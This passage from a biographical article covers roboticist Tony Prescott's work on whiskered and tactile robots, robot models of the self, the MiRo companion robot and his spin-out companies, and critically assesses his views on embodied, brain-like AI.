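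The same three researchers found a similar gain with ten grades of sandpaper in *Active touch for robust perception under position uncertainty* (2013). The robot didn't know how deeply its fingertip would press. The passive method was wrong by 1.4 grades on average and the active one by 0.4. When the researchers set the right depth in advance, the passive method also had an error of 0.4, so moving let a badly placed robot do as well as a carefully positioned one. The robot did better when it moved at once on a rough guess than when it waited until it was nearly sure of its position. However, the researchers had chosen the target depth from earlier results, so the robot did not have to discover where touch works best.

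Engineers still combine whiskers with this kind of control. *Whisker-based Active Tactile Perception for Contour Reconstruction* (2025), which cites both Prescott and Lepora, presents a whisker-like sensor for tracing the outlines of objects.

### Living Machines and the iCub

The rod experiment appeared in the proceedings of Living Machines 2013, the second meeting of an annual conference that Prescott founded with Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist and roboticist then working in Barcelona. The first meeting took place there in July 2012. The conference covers biomimetic systems and biohybrid systems, which join living and artificial parts, as human-machine interfaces do. Prescott, Lepora and Verschure later edited *Living Machines*, a handbook of the field that Oxford University Press published in 2018. Prescott's chapters in it cover mammals and mammal-like robots, among other subjects,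 and he also helped write a research roadmap and a survey of how universities teach the field.

The fingertip in the sandpaper test was made for the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Prescott could use the iCub to extend his method from rats to people. *Synthetic psychology*, the FutureLearn page for an interview with him, presents his robot rats and the iCub as two examples of the same approach.

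Prescott and Verschure were among the developers of DAC-h3, a cognitive architecture for the iCub robot that joins perception, memory, motivation and action in one system. DAC stands for distributed adaptive control, Verschure's theory of how the layers of the mind and brain work together. Its developers designed DAC-h3 to acquire and express knowledge about the world and the robot itself, and called it "proactive" because the robot could take the initiative. In the same period, Prescott led Sheffield's part in the European project What You Say Is What You Did, which ran from 2014 to 2017 with €3.5 million in funding, including €575,000 for Sheffield.

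### Memory, self and awareness

A robot that keeps knowledge about itself raises the question of what a self is. Prescott's approach was to break the sense of self into components and model them. He and his co-authors discussed this approach in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024.

People remember particular events as having happened to them, and the philosopher John Locke thought that this makes someone the same person over time. Prescott and his colleagues worked on artificial autobiographical memory for robots from the mid-2010s. They returned to it in *Synthesizing the temporal self*, a paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B* about robot models of memory for events.

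Another piece is the boundary between oneself and everything else. Prescott contributed two papers to a later issue of the same journal. *From being to identity* is about analysing the self and building one. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction* describes a model in which a robot learns to tell itself from the world. The model has a layered control architecture, like those he compared with brains in the 1990s.

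SCRATCHbot had already done something like this on a small scale. It cancelled the whisker signals that its own movements caused, and so separated them from signals that came from outside. Anyone can test for this ability, but having it does not show that SCRATCHbot had a sense of self. Nor does a robot show that it has one by accurately describing what it did yesterday, since it could be reading out a record that means nothing to it. To conclude that such a robot has a self, one must also hold that a self consists entirely of abilities like these.

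The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' unsigned report *Professor Tony Prescott delivers Christmas Lecture at Heriot-Watt University* identifies this premise in its account of a lecture Prescott gave in December 2014. Prescott had presented his research as a progression resembling the brain's evolution, from the brainstem to the cortex. The writer saw no obstacle on this path to full human-like performance, but only "if" one considers the philosophical objections to selves and consciousness in non-organic systems answered or empty.

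Prescott gave a partial answer in the lecture. He drew on Descartes, Locke and Hume to argue that the self, if it exists at all, does not belong only to humans or other animals, and straw polls showed much sympathy for this view in the audience. If he is right, being made of metal and plastic does not prevent a robot from having a self, but showing that any particular robot has one would take a separate argument.

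His work then turned to awareness. Prescott had a grant of £384,081 for CAVAA (Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture), a European project that ran from October 2022 to September 2026. "Counterfactual" refers to situations that could have happened but did not. A smaller Royal Society grant, from December 2023 to November 2025, funded research on how much awareness people attribute to robots, and Prescott's recent publications include work on a measure called the Awareness Attribution Scale. A high score would mean that people think a robot is aware, perhaps because of its face or voice.

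## Sheffield Robotics, two companies and his present work

Prescott had relied on engineers in Bristol for his whiskered robots. In 2011 the University of Sheffield and Sheffield Hallam University brought their robotics researchers together in the Sheffield Centre for Robotics (SCentRo), with Prescott, then in the psychology department, as director. SCentRo covered engineering, artificial intelligence, robotics and psychology, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' report *Creating robots that can think for themselves*. The centre received more than £1 million a year from the European Union and the UK research councils.

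The centre concentrated on assistive robots, which would help people with special needs at home or in schools and hospitals, and mobile robots, which would do jobs such as search and rescue, mine clearance and farming. Both would work closer to people than factory robots do, so they needed safe, flexible bodies and the ability to learn from experience. Prescott said he wanted robots to do dirty or dangerous work, such as entering burning buildings or decommissioning nuclear sites, rather than to replace people. Roger Moore, a computer scientist at Sheffield, wanted robots that could do more than respond from a script.

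On 2 September 2011 the public could see some of the robots at a conference SCentRo hosted. They included Shrewbot and a team of thirty robots for firefighters, called Guardian, which spread out as beacons, stayed in contact with one another and reported fires and other dangers. A helmet for use in smoke-filled buildings worked roughly like a rat's whiskers, detecting walls by ultrasound and buzzing to warn the wearer. Prescott had just finished a £10,000 project on "virtual whiskers" for hazardous environments, according to the University of Sheffield, and a grant of nearly £50,000 for a wearable touch device started that month.

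He also considered how robots would affect society. In 2011 and 2012 he led a working group on social impact and ethics for Robot Companions for Citizens, a candidate to become one of the European Union's large "flagship" research programmes. He later led Sheffield's part in the Human Brain Project, a flagship for which the university received €774,000 over four years.

By May 2016 the centre had become Sheffield Robotics. It is less clear when Prescott stopped directing it. In *Message from the Director of Sheffield Robotics, Professor Tony Prescott* (2020), he announced that he intended to step down in 2021. His university profile dates his directorship to 2011–2022, but the University of Sheffield still called him director when it publicised his 2023 review of robot brain models. The profile gives explicit dates and calls him the former director, so 2022 is probably right. In his 2020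 message he said that his research would continue to focus on biomimetic robots, and that he would also help put research to use in healthcare and education, partly by running a national task group on robotics skills.

### Consequential Robotics and MiRo

Prescott started his first company, Consequential Robotics, with the designer Sebastian Conran and Ben Mitchinson, who had led much of the whisker research. Conran had been a designer in residence at the university for five years. RoboticsTomorrow's launch announcement of May 2016, *University spin-out company with Sebastian Conran to develop next generation of robots*, described the company's main aim as developing companion and assistive robots to improve people's quality of life as they age. The university and IP Group, a firm that commercialises university research, took shares in the company.

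Consequential Robotics dates from 6 November 2014, before its launch, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CONSEQUENTIAL ROBOTICS LIMITED (09299166)*, and Conran was a director from that day. Companies House's *People for CONSEQUENTIAL ROBOTICS LIMITED (09299166)* records that Prescott and Mitchinson joined him on 6 May 2016. A company belonging to IP Group joined the board the same day, and IP Group's last seat ended in July 2017. IP Group may have kept its stake after that, since investors can hold shares without a board seat.

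The company's first product, MiRo, is a pet-sized robot with dog-like features. Conran's design firm had originally worked on it with the university and Eaglemoss, which publishes "partworks", products sold in instalments. According to the University of Sheffield, buyers were to assemble the robot over 80 instalments as it developed from a simple, reactive mammal into a thinking one. This plan suits a layered control architecture, because the reflexes can work before buyers add the higher layers.

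In *MiRo*, Prescott, Mitchinson and Conran (2017) described a robot with six senses and eight degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The launch announcement lists touch, light sensitivity, stereo vision, hearing, sonar for finding its way, and "cliff sensors" that keep it from falling off a table or down the stairs. The robot's controller combines layers with central mechanisms that integrate information and select actions. In a robot like this, a reflex alone can stop the wheels at the edge of a table, while a central mechanism selects between approaching a voice and responding to a hand on the robot's back. Prescott had argued in the 1990s that vertebrates have this arrangement, and MiRo used it in a commercial product.

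The company initially marketed MiRo to researchers developing companion robots and to universities that taught robot programming, rather than to older people. In 2017, Prescott and colleagues presented it as a platform for research and education, including research on robot-assisted therapy, and described its personality and appearance as emotionally engaging. Being engaging is a reasonable aim for a companion robot, but people can find a robot appealing without becoming any less lonely. To show that MiRo improves older people's lives, researchers would have to follow people who live with one and compare them with similar people who have, say, a soft toy or more visits.

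Ten years after the launch, robot animals in care were still at the trial stage. Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), by two researchers at Cardiff University, mentions a council in West Berkshire that has been trying out robotic pets in its care homes. The Cardiff researchers think a robot is unlikely to cure loneliness just by being there, because loneliness is a feeling that one's relationships are not good enough. They think it may do more by encouraging its owner to see friends. In a review they cite, systems that detect emotion from faces performed worst on older faces, so a companion robot that relied on such a system would misread the older people it was meant to comfort.

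Consequential Robotics has remained small. Companies House listed it as active, with accounts up to April 2024. Endole's *Consequential Robotics Limited*, a business-information page based on the company register, still listed it as active in October 2025, with four employees and net assets of about £66,000 in the latest accounts. The company does not report its turnover, so the accounts don't show how many robots it sells. Prescott's profile now describes the company's business as education and assistive living technologies, and calls the robot MiRo-e.

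### Software for other people's robots

The second company, Bettering Our Worlds (BOW), sells software rather than a robot. Different makes of robot usually need different programs, so developing applications for them is expensive. BOW's development kit lets programmers work in a language they already know and move an application from one make to another.

The company began in March 2020 as Cyberselves Universal and changed its name in December 2022, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BETTERING OUR WORLDS (BOW) LTD (12516316)*. In 2014 and 2015, Prescott had led a £50,000 research project called Cyberselves in Immersive Technologies. He also worked on telepresence, in which a person controls a distant robot and senses the world through it, and was a finalist in the 2022 ANA Avatar competition for such robots.

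In January 2025 BOW raised £4 million from investors led by Northern Gritstone (University of Sheffield, 2025). Prescott, a co-founder and the company's chief scientific advisor, said that its technology grew out of his group's research on brain-inspired robotics. Daniel Camilleri, another founder, was its chief technology officer.

### His present post

As of late 2026, Prescott is Professor of Cognitive Robotics in the University of Sheffield's School of Computer Science. He moved there from psychology sometime between 2017, when the university's research repository filed the MiRo paper under psychology, and 2023, when he published his review as a member of computer science. At first he kept the title Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience, which an older university page gives alongside his new department, and his title changed to Cognitive Robotics later. His research had combined psychology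 and computer science since his doctorate.

He co-chairs the Living Machines conference and is a member of the Sheffield Neuroscience Institute. He has also been joint lead for knowledge exchange and entrepreneurship, according to an older copy of his University of Sheffield profile, but the current profile omits this role. Teaching with robots has become a larger part of his work. He founded a network on skills and education in robotics and AI, and from 2023 to 2025 he worked on two projects on using robots in education, together worth about £121,000.

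### Public views on robots and AI

Prescott edited the journal *Connection Science* from 2014 to 2020 and published an article there in 2017, *Robots are not just tools*. It challenged British ethical principles for robotics, drawn up in 2010, that describe robots as tools. In 2021 he published *Are friends electric?*, an article in *iScience* on the benefits and risks of human–robot relationships. By then he was also selling a robot designed to engage people's emotions, so the risks applied to his own product too.

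His views on AI follow from his research on the brain. When he and Stuart Wilson published their review in 2023, the university's announcement gave two reasons why systems such as ChatGPT were unlikely to think like a human brain, however much data their makers used. The first is that a brain belongs to a body that senses and acts, which gives its processing a meaning that patterns in data lack. The second is that the brain's subsystems are arranged in a similar way in all vertebrates, from fish to humans, and AI systems lack this arrangement.

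*The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, which Routledge published in 2024, presented this argument to general readers. The book compares brains with computers and discusses whether AI could become self-aware, along with social risks such as algorithmic bias. Prescott proposed linking several specialised AIs into one brain-like system and putting it in a robot. In the University of Sheffield's announcement of the book, *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*, he said that AI would remain incapable of scientific discovery and aspects of creativity and imagination until its builders gave it a brain-like architecture.

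He presented the book at a launch event that the University of Sheffield reported in its *News* listing in January 2025. The report, *Professor Tony Prescott launches new book ‘The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence’*, summarises his view that current AI had narrow knowledge of specific domains, and that more brain-like AIs in robots would understand the world better. "Narrow" was already a doubtful description because, although most AI systems of the time did specialise, a single language model could answer questions on a very wide range of subjects, and some could also interpret pictures.

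Since then, AI systems without bodies have solved famous open problems in mathematics and learned to carry out long software projects with little help. If mathematics counts as science, his prediction about discovery has failed. One could defend a weaker version, since mathematicians need much less contact with the physical world than biologists do. His claim about understanding is harder to test. Prescott objects that a language model learns how words relate to one another but not how they relate to things, and a mathematical proof does not settle whether he is right. But if a system can make discoveries without this kind of understanding, then such understanding matters less for intelligence than he thought.

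The argument from the brain also has a gap. The fact that all vertebrates share an architecture is good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that nothing else would. Vertebrates inherited it from common ancestors, and evolution has had to build on what was there, a constraint that engineers don't have.

In 2024 Prescott's group tried a modest version of his proposal by exhibiting a talking MiRo-e at Sheffield's Festival of the Mind. The prototype, which the University of Sheffield's *Hey MiRo!* presents in a short video, combined the robot with language models and AI for perception, so that people could talk to it about what was going on around them. If Prescott is right, a language model in a robot should understand things that the same model cannot learn from text. An exhibit can't test this, but an experiment could, by asking the same model the same questions with and without the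 robot's senses and movements.

Prescott was due to return to these questions on 2 September 2026, in a talk for the BCS Edinburgh Branch. He planned to cover "agentic AI", which carries out tasks on its own, and his laboratory's work on sensing, memory and the sense of self in robots. In the synopsis he asks whether AI understands anything and whether superintelligence is close, and leaves both questions open.
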